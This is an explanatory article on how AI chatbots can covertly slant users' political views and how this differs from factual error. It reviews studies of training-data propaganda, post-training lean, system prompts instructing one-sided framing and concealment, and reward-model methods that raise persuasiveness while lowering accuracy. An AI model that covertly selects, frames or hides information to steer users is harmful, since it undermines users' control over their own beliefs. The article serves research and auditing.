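# Hidden persuasion by AI chatbots, and how it differs from factual error

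## Two worries about chatbots: wrong answers and hidden influence

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Many people now ask chatbots questions they once typed into a search engine, including questions about politics and voting. One worry is that a chatbot may state something false. Another is that it may move users towards a view without their noticing, either because somebody set it up to do so or because it has a bias that nobody chose. An invented example shows why these two harms call for different evidence and different remedies.

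### One voter, two answers

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about Measure 12, a fictional proposal to raise the county sales tax by half a cent to fund buses. The chatbot presents the arguments for and against the tax fairly and at similar length. But it also says that postal ballots must reach the county by 5 November, when the actual deadline is 3 November.

Now suppose the same voter gets a different answer, with the correct date. It states that the tax would pay for forty new buses, that the county expects shorter waits on the main routes, and that the hospital and two large employers support the measure. All of this is true. But the answer omits that sales taxes take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, that the county has not yet spent the money from its last bus levy, and that the measure has opponents.

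The wrong date is a factual error that anyone can check with a reliable source such as the county election office. It may keep the voter from voting, whichever way they would have voted, but correcting one sentence fixes it. The one-sided answer contains no false statement to correct, and a voter who has never heard the opposing case has no reason to look for it. Researchers who study the press call this informational bias. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* that it "can consist entirely of accurate claims".

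A single lopsided answer still proves little, because every short answer leaves something out. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques that are each defensible alone and add up to a bias only across many answers. One example is a sentence reporting that a speech went down well but contained controversial claims. Swapping the two halves keeps the same facts but leaves a different impression. Evidence of a slant, meaning a consistent lean in what a chatbot selects, stresses, frames or omits, therefore has to come from comparing answers to many requests, such as requests for the case in favour of Measure 12 and requests for the case against it. A slant becomes hidden influence when it shifts what users believe without their recognising its effect.

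### Where a slant can enter an answer

Hidden influence can enter a chatbot as early as the text it learns from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text used to train models, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, shared long runs of words with those articles. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of them.

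To test whether such text changes a model, the team trained Llama 2 13B, an openly available model, further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction. Llama 2's original training included relatively little Chinese, which may have made it easier to influence than a large commercial system. Waight and colleagues believe that governments have so far influenced chatbots unintentionally, by shaping their own press, which the models were then trained on.

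Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that it makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Some developers filter state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian propaganda on the grounds that Russian law suppresses the alternatives, leaving a single viewpoint on some topics. Developers who filter this way are also choosing which views a model is trained on, even when their reasons are good.

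The next stage is post-training, in which developers turn a raw text predictor, or "base model", into an assistant by training it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked three models US policy questions before and after post-training and placed the answers on the same scale as those of American voters. The base models were mostly near the political centre, while the post-trained versions were close to the average strong Democrat. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports a similar shift.

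Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, place the lean earlier in training. In the web text behind three open models, they found between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the post-training data they examined, the ratio was between 4.5 and 6.3. In the one model family they could follow through every stage, the base model already leaned the same way as the later versions. The two studies' results can be reconciled, because base models follow instructions badly and answer inconsistently, which pulls their average towards the middle and can hide a weak lean. Post-training may then strengthen a tendency that was already there. Neither study settles how much each stage contributes, and Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation between data and answers does not prove that one causes the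 other.

An operator can steer a finished model without retraining it by adding a paragraph to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. This method drew public attention in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began raising a claim about South African politics in unrelated conversations. Subtler instructions are easy to write. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested their own chatbot with a prompt on social media and mental health that included the line "Keep the framing on benefits." The prompt also barred the chatbot from volunteering harms or caveats and from disclosing its lean. A similar instruction about Measure 12 would produce something very close to the one-sided answer above.

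The same prompt told the chatbot to word its web searches to turn up evidence of benefits. Web search is the fourth entry point. Many chatbots look up web pages and compose an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Lai and colleagues tested how slant in the sources carries over into the answers. They took 1,907 questions about the news and paired each with three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source. They then broke answers based on each article into single facts, about 71,400 in all, and labelled some 5,200 of them as slanted by selection or emphasis. When models were given all three articles, their answers included slanted facts, and more from some political sides than from others. Which side gained most varied between generations of models. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted, so the test is better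 for comparing models than for measuring the absolute amount of bias. Still, the results show that giving a chatbot sources from every side does not guarantee a balanced answer. Outsiders can also exploit web search by publishing pages designed for chatbots to find.

Advertising could also become a source of hidden influence. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT at the start of 2026, according to KESQ's *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT* (2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, the system runs an auction, and a sponsored placement appears. OpenAI has also tested "Sponsored Agents", in which clicking an advertisement opens a chat with a business-sponsored agent, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026). The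 advertisements are aimed at people on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) analyses their exposure. An advertisement that users recognise as one is open persuasion. The influence would be hidden if payment changed which products or arguments the answer itself mentioned without users knowing.

### How errors arise at the same points

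Factual errors can enter at most of these stages without anyone intending them to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some false statements are a statistical by-product of learning from text, because a model that cannot tell a true statement from a plausible false one will sometimes produce the false one. These errors then persist because of the way developers grade models.

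On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of naming the right ballot deadline earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Training for high scores therefore favours a confident date. If a wrong answer cost a point, guessing would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and admitting doubt would score better, so Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of existing tests.

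Post-training can also add errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its survey of explanations that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree with users when it should correct them. After training, an operator may leave last year's election date in the system prompt, or the chatbot may retrieve an old county web page. Paid placement fits this pattern less well, because someone chose to put the false claim in the advertisement.

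Errors and hidden influence can enter a chatbot's answers at the same points, so fixing one can leave the other in place or even introduce it. For example, if someone replaces the outdated county page with three accurate pages from the campaign for Measure 12, the chatbot will give the correct deadline, but its answer will be one-sided.

### From propaganda to persuasive chatbots

People worried about hidden influence from propaganda and advertising long before chatbots existed. By 1953, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues had described what makes persuasion work, including how much the audience trusts the communicator, what the message contains and what the audience is already inclined to believe. Search engines and recommendation systems later raised the possibility that companies might shape opinion less visibly, through the order in which they show information. *Evidence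 of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) cites earlier tests of search rankings around the 2016 US presidential election and the 2020 primaries.

*Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper for a conference on AI and ethics, combined these ideas and applied them to language models. It cited state information campaigns, an advertising industry that spent more than $700 billion in 2021, and recommendation systems that might profit from making their users more predictable. The paper argued that chatbots would also make it possible to tailor a message to one listener at almost no cost. In its hypothetical example, a user asks a companion chatbot about dinner, and it names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. The same chatbot might ask its user about a televised debate and then cast doubt on one of the candidates.

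In the paper's account, a chatbot can persuade people without anyone intending it to. One example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's model LaMDA was sentient, though Google did not want to convince him. Another was GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had written that the moon's environment needed protecting for the sake of its many plants and animals. The authors considered bans, labels for AI agents, legal remedies and a push for truthful AI, and judged that none would fully solve the problem. Requiring only that each sentence be true would have corrected the voter's deadline but would not have supplied the missing arguments. The paper is historically useful because it identified the problem early, but it relied on examples and imagined cases, and experiments are needed to measure how much chatbots actually persuade people.

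### What a reader needs for the experiments

Comparing people who discuss Measure 12 with a chatbot to people who do not is a poor way to measure the chatbot's effect, because those who ask may be more interested in politics or already leaning one way. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to the persuasive chatbot or to a control group, which might use an ordinary chatbot or chat about something harmless. Velez and colleagues, for example, had some participants hold a conversation about impressions of autumn. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so if their views later differ by more than chance can explain, the persuasive chatbot must have caused the difference.

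Researchers often measure views on a five-point scale, from strong opposition to strong support. Half a point on such a scale means more when almost everyone gives the same answer than when answers are scattered, and different studies use different scales. Many therefore divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread:

effect in SDs = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ SD

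In the study by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The standard deviation was about 1.36 points, so the shift was about 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 64% of it.

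Other results are given in percentage points, so a rise in support from 40% to 45% is a rise of five points. Velez and colleagues also recast one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, counting support as yes and a neutral or opposed answer as no. On that question, the same conversation produced a shift of 21 percentage points. The two units have no fixed conversion rate, because the percentage-point figure changes only when people cross the line between no and yes. Someone who moves from strong to mild opposition doesn't affect it, so the figure depends on how many people start near that line.

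Chance affects every such estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how much. For the 21-point shift, the interval ran from 16.9 to 24.9 points. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect but don't prove there is none. If the interval is wide because the study was too small to measure the effect precisely, a large effect is still possible. Only a narrow interval around zero rules out large effects.

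An experiment's setting affects what it measures. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, assign them a message or a conversation, and ask their views, usually straight afterwards. This measures the effect of a persuasive conversation once it takes place. A field experiment randomises what happens while people use a product roughly as they normally would, so its result also depends on whether the subject ever comes up. Analysts usually compare everyone assigned to each group, including people the message never reached. If a message moves each person who sees it by 0.3 SD, but only a third of the group sees it, the average effect across the group is 0.1 SD.

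Persuasion studies have long found larger effects in controlled experiments than in everyday life, a gap Hovland tried to explain as early as 1959. Experiments with chatbots could in principle underestimate the everyday effect instead. A survey participant typically uses an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas an everyday user may trust one that remembers earlier conversations and can return to a subject over several weeks.

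## What separates hidden influence from factual error

An experiment can show how much a chatbot changed people's opinions, but not whether the change harmed them. A voter who changes sides on Measure 12 after learning how the tax works is better informed, even though a chatbot caused the change. Calling an influence harmful requires an account of what makes influence harmful. Philosophers and AI researchers have offered several, and they disagree most about a chatbot whose slant nobody chose.

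### Accounts of manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in AI research, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, and it includes honest argument. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or misleads a person's judgment instead of giving reasons the person can inspect. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) call it "hidden influence", the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. Their later article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), describes the online form, in which someone uses information technology to target and exploit weak points in another person's decision-making. The target may lose money, but Susser et al. think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's control over their own beliefs and choices.

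Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, write that people persuaded by open argument understand why they changed their minds and can stand by the new view, while people who discover that they have been manipulated feel "played" and cannot make sense of their own motives. Klenk and Hancock (2019), however, argue that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Such tests are hard to design because it is much easier to survey what people believe than how much control they had in forming those beliefs.

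El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. The team, most of it at Google DeepMind, defines manipulation by the text a system produces. A manipulative output meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do.
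2. It exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information.
3. It is likely to weaken the user's independence or the quality of the decision.

This lets El-Sayed's team separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Someone might give a parent good reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The persuasion was honest even though the outcome is bad. Manipulating people into a choice that turns out well still wrongs them, according to many accounts, because it fails to respect their ability to reason.

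None of the three conditions involves intent. Ordinary definitions of lying and deception require a speaker who means to mislead, and researchers disagree about whether a language model can mean to do anything. Jones and Bergen describe two ways around this problem. Researchers can drop intent and count any output as deceptive if it is false or leaves people with false beliefs, or they can replace intent with something observable, such as whether the system's behaviour changes with its rewards or instructions. Jones and Bergen reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can answer truthfully but misleads people when its rewards or instructions favour doing so.

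### A slant nobody chose

Suppose the chatbot favours Measure 12 because its training text contained many articles by supporters of public transport, and its developers never noticed. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained to behave in line with human values may also drift to the political left without anyone intending it. The paper concedes that much of the research on political bias uses poor methods, but treats the number of studies that agree as convincing. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share the same flaws, such as relying on multiple-choice questionnaires written for people.

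El-Sayed's team quotes a definition from Susser and his co-authors, in which a manipulator influences people "intentionally and covertly". The pro-tax slant is covert, but it is not manipulation because nobody intends to influence the voter. That could change if the developers learn of the slant and leave it alone because it suits them. They would then have chosen it, even though the answers stayed the same.

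El-Sayed and colleagues judge manipulation by the chatbot's answer, regardless of its developers' motives, so outsiders can apply their test without access to internal emails. Their list of persuasive techniques includes cherry-picking, which steers attention towards some facts and away from others that may matter more. An answer that omits the burden on poor households could therefore count as manipulative, but it probably would not if it opened with the new buses and then mentioned the burden. They place cherry-picking among techniques with an intermediate risk of harm, below threats and fearmongering.

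The broadest intent-free definition also covers the slanted answer if it leaves the voter with a false belief, such as that the measure has no serious opponents. But it covers the wrong ballot deadline too, so it would count an honest mistake as deception and erase the difference between the two harms. Jones and Bergen accept this to some extent because ordinary mistakes also matter for risks such as the pollution of information sources. Looking at incentives keeps the difference. The chatbot's slant is strategic if it favours the tax only when a sponsor is paying, but not if it favours the tax whatever its instructions and rewards.

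Judging hidden influence by a chatbot's outputs, rather than by anyone's intent, better captures the effect on voters, because they lose the same information whether or not anyone planned it. Intent matters more for deciding whom to blame. A slant that nobody chose can therefore still be hidden influence, even under definitions that don't count it as "manipulation".

### How true statements mislead

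Selection can mislead even a careful reader who doesn't know it is happening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten facts bear on Measure 12 and the chatbot mentions three, all of them favourable. A voter thinks it equally likely that the ten facts split five to five or eight to two in favour. If the chatbot had picked its three facts at random, the chance of three favourable ones would be:

- five to five: 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 ≈ 8%
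- eight to two: 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 ≈ 47%

An answer with three favourable facts is more than five times as likely if the facts overall are mostly favourable, so the voter should become about 85% confident that they are. This reasoning is sound and fails only because the chatbot did not pick the facts at random. A voter who read the same three facts in a campaign leaflet would have expected them to be favourable and learned little about the overall balance. The chatbot's true statements mislead the voter because it concealed how it selected them.

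Framing can influence people even when nothing is left out. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people may see a medical treatment differently depending on whether they hear its survival rate or its mortality rate, though the data are the same. A chatbot could likewise describe the bus tax as half a cent on the dollar, or as $100 a year for a household that spends $20,000 on taxable goods. The order of a list can also steer people. If a user asks for the most important political questions, the topics listed first may become the starting point for the user's later thinking.

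All wording involves some selection and framing. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. Judging such cases depends partly on what readers know about the speaker. Readers can allow for the bias of a campaigner who argues only one side, but a chatbot that presents itself as a general adviser invites them to treat its selection of facts as fair.

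### Propaganda and planted falsehoods

Propaganda is organised communication meant to move many people towards a view that serves its sponsor. It may use true or false statements, and its audience may know who is behind it. It becomes hidden influence when a chatbot passes it on without naming the sponsor. The Chinese state media articles that Waight and her colleagues found in training data can work this way. A newspaper's readers can see who publishes it, but a chatbot's users cannot tell that the same newspaper helped to shape an answer. Propaganda written for newspaper readers can therefore slant a chatbot's answers even though nobody chose that slant for the chatbot.

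A planted falsehood is both an error and propaganda. Suppose opponents of Measure 12 publish a web page falsely claiming that its tax would apply to groceries, and a chatbot finds the page and repeats the claim. Anyone can check the claim against the text of the measure. Correcting it fixes the answer, but the opponents can still plant another falsehood or switch to true but one-sided statements. The false claim would look the same if the chatbot had made it up, so an investigator has to trace its source or notice that the errors keep favouring one side.

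Hidden influence and factual error may be linked. In survey experiments, methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and the US Federal Trade Commission holds that steering a chatbot makes it less accurate.

### Five points of comparison

| | Factual error | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a single answer | A reliable source can settle it | Usually inconclusive, since a slant shows only across many answers |
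| Direction of the effects | Often scattered, so that many cancel out | Mostly one way |
| Who gains | Usually nobody | A sponsor or, if nobody chose the slant, whichever side it favours |
| What it damages | A particular belief | A person's control over forming beliefs |
| Who could discover it | Any user who looks up the fact | People who compare many answers, or who can see the training data and system prompt |

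These contrasts are typical but have exceptions. A wrong deadline for postal votes helps one side if the other side's supporters vote by post more often, even though it looks like an error that benefits nobody. A slant that nobody chose or sponsored may still help a company that is unaware of it.

Hidden influence is also harder to undo than a factual error. A voter who was given the wrong deadline loses nothing if the correction comes in time. But when voters learn that a chatbot has been leaving out one side for months, they have no list of false beliefs to correct. They have to reconsider every opinion those conversations may have affected, without knowing which ones changed.

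Hidden influence is hard to discover because users see only their own conversations. Few are likely to ask the same question in several languages, yet *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the language shifted a model's stance more effectively than the other methods tested. Auditors who ask a chatbot many questions can see more, but it may answer them differently from other people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, report that part of the slant measured in such audits comes from the model adapting its answers to the person it infers is asking. An audit can therefore detect a real pattern that ordinary users never encounter, or miss one that they do.

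### Ten thousand changed votes

The direction of influence matters a lot. Suppose chatbots cause 10,000 people to change their vote on a ballot measure. Each changed vote moves the margin by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it.

If the changes are independent of each other and equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel out. The typical imbalance is the square root of the number of changes, which is 100, so the margin typically moves by about 200 votes:

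2 × √10,000 = 200

"Typically" here refers to the standard deviation, and in about a third of such elections the margin would move by more than 200. If all the changes go the same way, the margin moves by 20,000 votes, a hundred times as much:

2 × 10,000 = 20,000

The gap between the effects of scattered changes and changes in one direction grows with the number of people affected. If a million people switch their votes, scattered switches typically move the margin by about 2,000 votes, while switches in one direction move it by two million. Even if only 51% of the million go one way and 49% the other, the margin moves by 40,000 votes on average, twenty times the typical result of scattered switches.

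The comparison assumes that errors are independent, but one model may repeat the same error to everyone who asks. If a widely used chatbot wrongly tells people that Measure 12 would tax groceries, most of those who change their vote will probably switch to opposing it, and the margin could move almost as far as it would under deliberate steering. In a milder case, ten different errors might change 1,000 votes each, with each error equally likely to help either side. The typical shift in the margin would then be 2 × 1,000 × √10, or about 6,300 votes. Independence keeps the net effect of errors small, and errors are less independent in a market with few chatbots.

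Hidden influence can also partly cancel out if rival models lean in opposite directions. If 6,000 of the changed votes go to one side and 4,000 to the other, the margin moves by 4,000, instead of the 20,000 it would move if they all went to one side. There is some evidence that models lean differently. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes research in which Google's Gemini favoured progressive values and xAI's Grok tended towards conservative nationalism. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ordinary answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal on average, while Grok's leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

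Competition between chatbots does not guarantee balance. All nine models leaned the same way on 8 of the 24 international and political disputes in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, so switching between them would not have offered a user the other view. Even when opposing influences cancel out, this protects only the election result. If 5,000 votes move each way, the margin is unchanged, but 10,000 people have voted differently because of an influence they did not recognise.

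The direction of the influence may even depend on the user. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model of an AI adviser that tilts its political advice. In the model, better-informed people receive less tilted advice, and the distortion matters most when people's political preferences and factual beliefs point in different directions. Such tilting could push voters apart without changing the vote margin much, so a study that reports only the average change in opinion could miss it.

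### The objection that no neutral baseline exists

Calling an answer slanted implies that an unslanted one is possible. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because neutrality is subjective and training data, algorithms and users all introduce biases.

Fact-checkers cannot look up whether Measure 12's shorter bus waits justify a heavier burden on poor households. Possible baselines for judging slant also have problems. Giving each side equal space can make a weak argument look as good as a strong one. Following expert opinion brings in the experts' values along with their knowledge, and following public opinion favours whatever the majority already thinks. If every baseline is open to dispute, people who complain about slant may only be objecting that the chatbot disagrees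 with them.

Measuring a chatbot's absolute distance from neutrality poses a serious problem, because researchers have to decide what perfect neutrality would be. Deliberate steering by a secret instruction is easier to measure, because they can compare the chatbot's answers with and without the instruction. An unchosen slant is harder to measure because there is no version of the model without it to use as a baseline.

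Fisher's team also thinks neutrality is worth pursuing. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and the published version proposes eight techniques for approximating it. But judging which of two answers is closer to neutral still requires a standard, and several researchers have proposed ones that do not depend on finding a political centre.

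### Separating preference from honesty with evidence

David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for research on forecasting, distinguish what a model favours from how well it handles evidence. They set out their framework in Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a page seeking funding for the project. Viewpoint preference (VP) is a model's tendency to describe some views, people or institutions more favourably than others, whether or not the facts justify it. Epistemic integrity (EI) combines several abilities, including testing claims impartially, recalling facts correctly, presenting opposing arguments fairly and making forecasts with the right degree of confidence. Ideological bias (IB) is the preference that remains after taking integrity into account:

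IB = VP × (1 − EI)

If two models both have a viewpoint preference of 0.6, one with an integrity score of 0.9 would have an ideological bias of 0.06, while one with a score of 0.4 would have a bias of 0.36. A model with perfect integrity would have no ideological bias, however strongly it favoured one side, because its preference would reflect the evidence. This answers part of the objection, because neutrality between a true claim and a false one is not a virtue. For example, a model that rejects a flat Earth is not biased against people who believe in it.

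Rozado and Tetlock propose measuring integrity with "turnabout tests", which give a model matched cases that differ only in their political cues. For Measure 12, a tester might show the model the same study of bus waits twice, once with a left-wing sponsor and once with a right-wing one. If the model calls the study rigorous in one case and flimsy in the other, it is applying a double standard. The tester can detect this without knowing what the neutral verdict on the tax would be.

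A 2026 update on Manifund describes tests of thirty models. When the models judged mostly non-political material, such as mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs, the politics of the person who produced it made only a modest difference to their judgments. On average the models leaned left, and the lean shrank as models became more capable. When the evidence itself was politically framed, as in news articles or data on the effects of a policy, the lean was larger and more capable models did no better. Telling models to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the bias but did not remove it. The researchers have not yet given people the same tasks, so they don't know whether the models are more or less consistent than their users.

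The framework fits some kinds of hidden influence better than others. A model could treat both versions of the bus study identically, score well on every test, and still leave out the burden on poor households because an operator told it to. The voter depends on what the model includes in its answer, but its integrity would describe only what it can do. Testers would therefore have to examine the chatbot with the operator's instructions in place. The formula also requires someone to decide how to combine very different abilities into one score. It cannot settle disputes about values, where two equally honest advisers may reach opposite conclusions.

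Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, raises a similar concern about double standards. In an exploratory audit of two chat models, the models' expectations about what a source would think seemed to affect how they judged the merits of its argument. Loi proposes that AI systems should follow explicit rules for forming and expressing beliefs, which people could inspect and dispute. Publishing these rules would let users discount a chatbot's advice as they would a campaign leaflet, though it would not make the chatbot neutral.

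### Standards based on approval and deliberation

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that earns as much approval as possible from both sides of a disagreement while keeping the two levels of approval close together. Suppose supporters and opponents of Measure 12 rate three answers from 0 to 1. Answer A scores 0.80 with supporters and 0.40 with opponents, answer B scores 0.65 and 0.62, and answer C scores 0.50 with both. C is equally approved by both sides, but both prefer B, so C is ruled out. B is the neutral choice because its gap is smaller than A's. This rule prevents a chatbot from qualifying as neutral by giving answers that everyone dislikes equally.

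In a test of the idea, 7,434 people in the United States rated answers on 20 issues such as abortion, gun control and immigration. Answers with a short paragraph for each side most often came closest to the standard. The two sides' average approval of these answers differed by less than five percentage points, and people rated them less than ten points lower than answers that took their own side. People who disagree about an issue can often agree on what a good answer looks like, even without a philosophical baseline.

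Readers' approval of an answer is a weaker guide when they don't know what the answer leaves out. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about abortion and would notice if a chatbot omitted one side. Few voters know whether their county has spent the money from its last bus levy, so supporters and opponents of Measure 12 might both approve of an answer that omits this information.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) evaluates a chatbot by how it changes people's views instead of by its answers. Its standard comes from deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Because the process exposes people to opposing views and better information,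 Hewitt's team treats the resulting changes in opinion as an example of acceptable influence. People can accept the process without agreeing in advance which way opinion should move.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four earlier US polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbot behaviour. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models about either one group of the proposals or travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. Among people who discussed the proposals, answers moved an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale for the US political questions and 1.30 points for the questions about AI. Some of that movement is the normal variation that appears whenever people answer the same question twice.

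The direction of the changes is more informative, because proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after chatbot conversations. If the two were unrelated, a link this strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time for the political questions and 1% for the AI questions. Conversations about travel produced no such link. The six models also had very similar effects, which is evidence that rival chatbots would not cancel out each other's influence, at least on these subjects.

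But the chatbot conversations left the gap between Democrats and Republicans practically unchanged, whereas deliberation in the polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views do, though they did not test this explanation.

A chatbot can also move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll but by worse means. Citizens who studied a bus tax might come to favour it slightly more. A chatbot that hid every drawback of the tax could move voters much further and still pass a test that checked only direction. The benchmark compares average changes over many proposals, so steering on a single proposal might barely affect the result. Hewitt's team acknowledges that similar outcomes do not prove a similar process. It also notes that experts must choose what goes into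 the briefing materials, that polls go out of date, and that a chatbot with better information might rightly move people the other way. The team therefore recommends investigating large differences case by case, with particular concern for any that benefit the company behind the model.

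## Survey experiments: how far an openly persuasive chatbot moves opinions

In most survey experiments on persuasion, the chatbot openly argues for one side. These experiments measure how far such arguments can move people's opinions, but they don't measure hidden influence. Researchers can also use them to check whether more persuasive chatbots make more false claims.

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025. It reports three experiments in which 42,357 adults in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons. Most then talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position, and all participants later rated their agreement again. The 707 positions were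 balanced between left and right. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

These conversations moved opinion towards the chatbot's side by an average of 9.4 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the shift was 15.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues call these "percentage points", but they measure movement on the 100-point agreement scale, not the share of people who changed sides. Reading a single 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved it about 2.9 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

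### Training and instructions mattered more than size

Across all the models in the *Science* experiments, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.1). The pattern was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, using the same method for each. Among models that companies had trained for conversation in their own ways, size was not reliably linked to persuasion. The role of size matters because, if it decided how persuasive a chatbot is, the few organisations that can afford the largest models would have an advantage.

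The researchers tested versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025 that are probably the same size. In a direct comparison, the newer one moved opinion 3.5 points further. The researchers estimate that achieving the same gain through size alone would take more than a hundred times the computation. The gain probably came from a change in OpenAI's post-training, though outsiders can't see what the company changed.

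The team also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. The second method used a reward model, a separate AI system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to open models, which had averaged 7.3 without it, but an average of only 0.6 points to companies' own models. It made Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the study, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore build an effective persuader without a large AI company's help or safeguards.

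Instructions had an effect of similar size. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. One told it to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described strategies such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, which told the chatbot to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to persuade. Moral appeals and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, did worse than the plain instruction.

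Personal tailoring, a common worry about AI persuasion, added only 0.4 points on average. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons and, in some versions, nine further details such as age and political party. No form of tailoring added more than one point. But a chatbot without this information could still adapt to what the person wrote during the conversation, so the result shows only that having the information in advance adds little.

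### More persuasion, less accuracy

To check accuracy, the team used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. A version of the model with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. But most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate:

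| Change | Effect on opinion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
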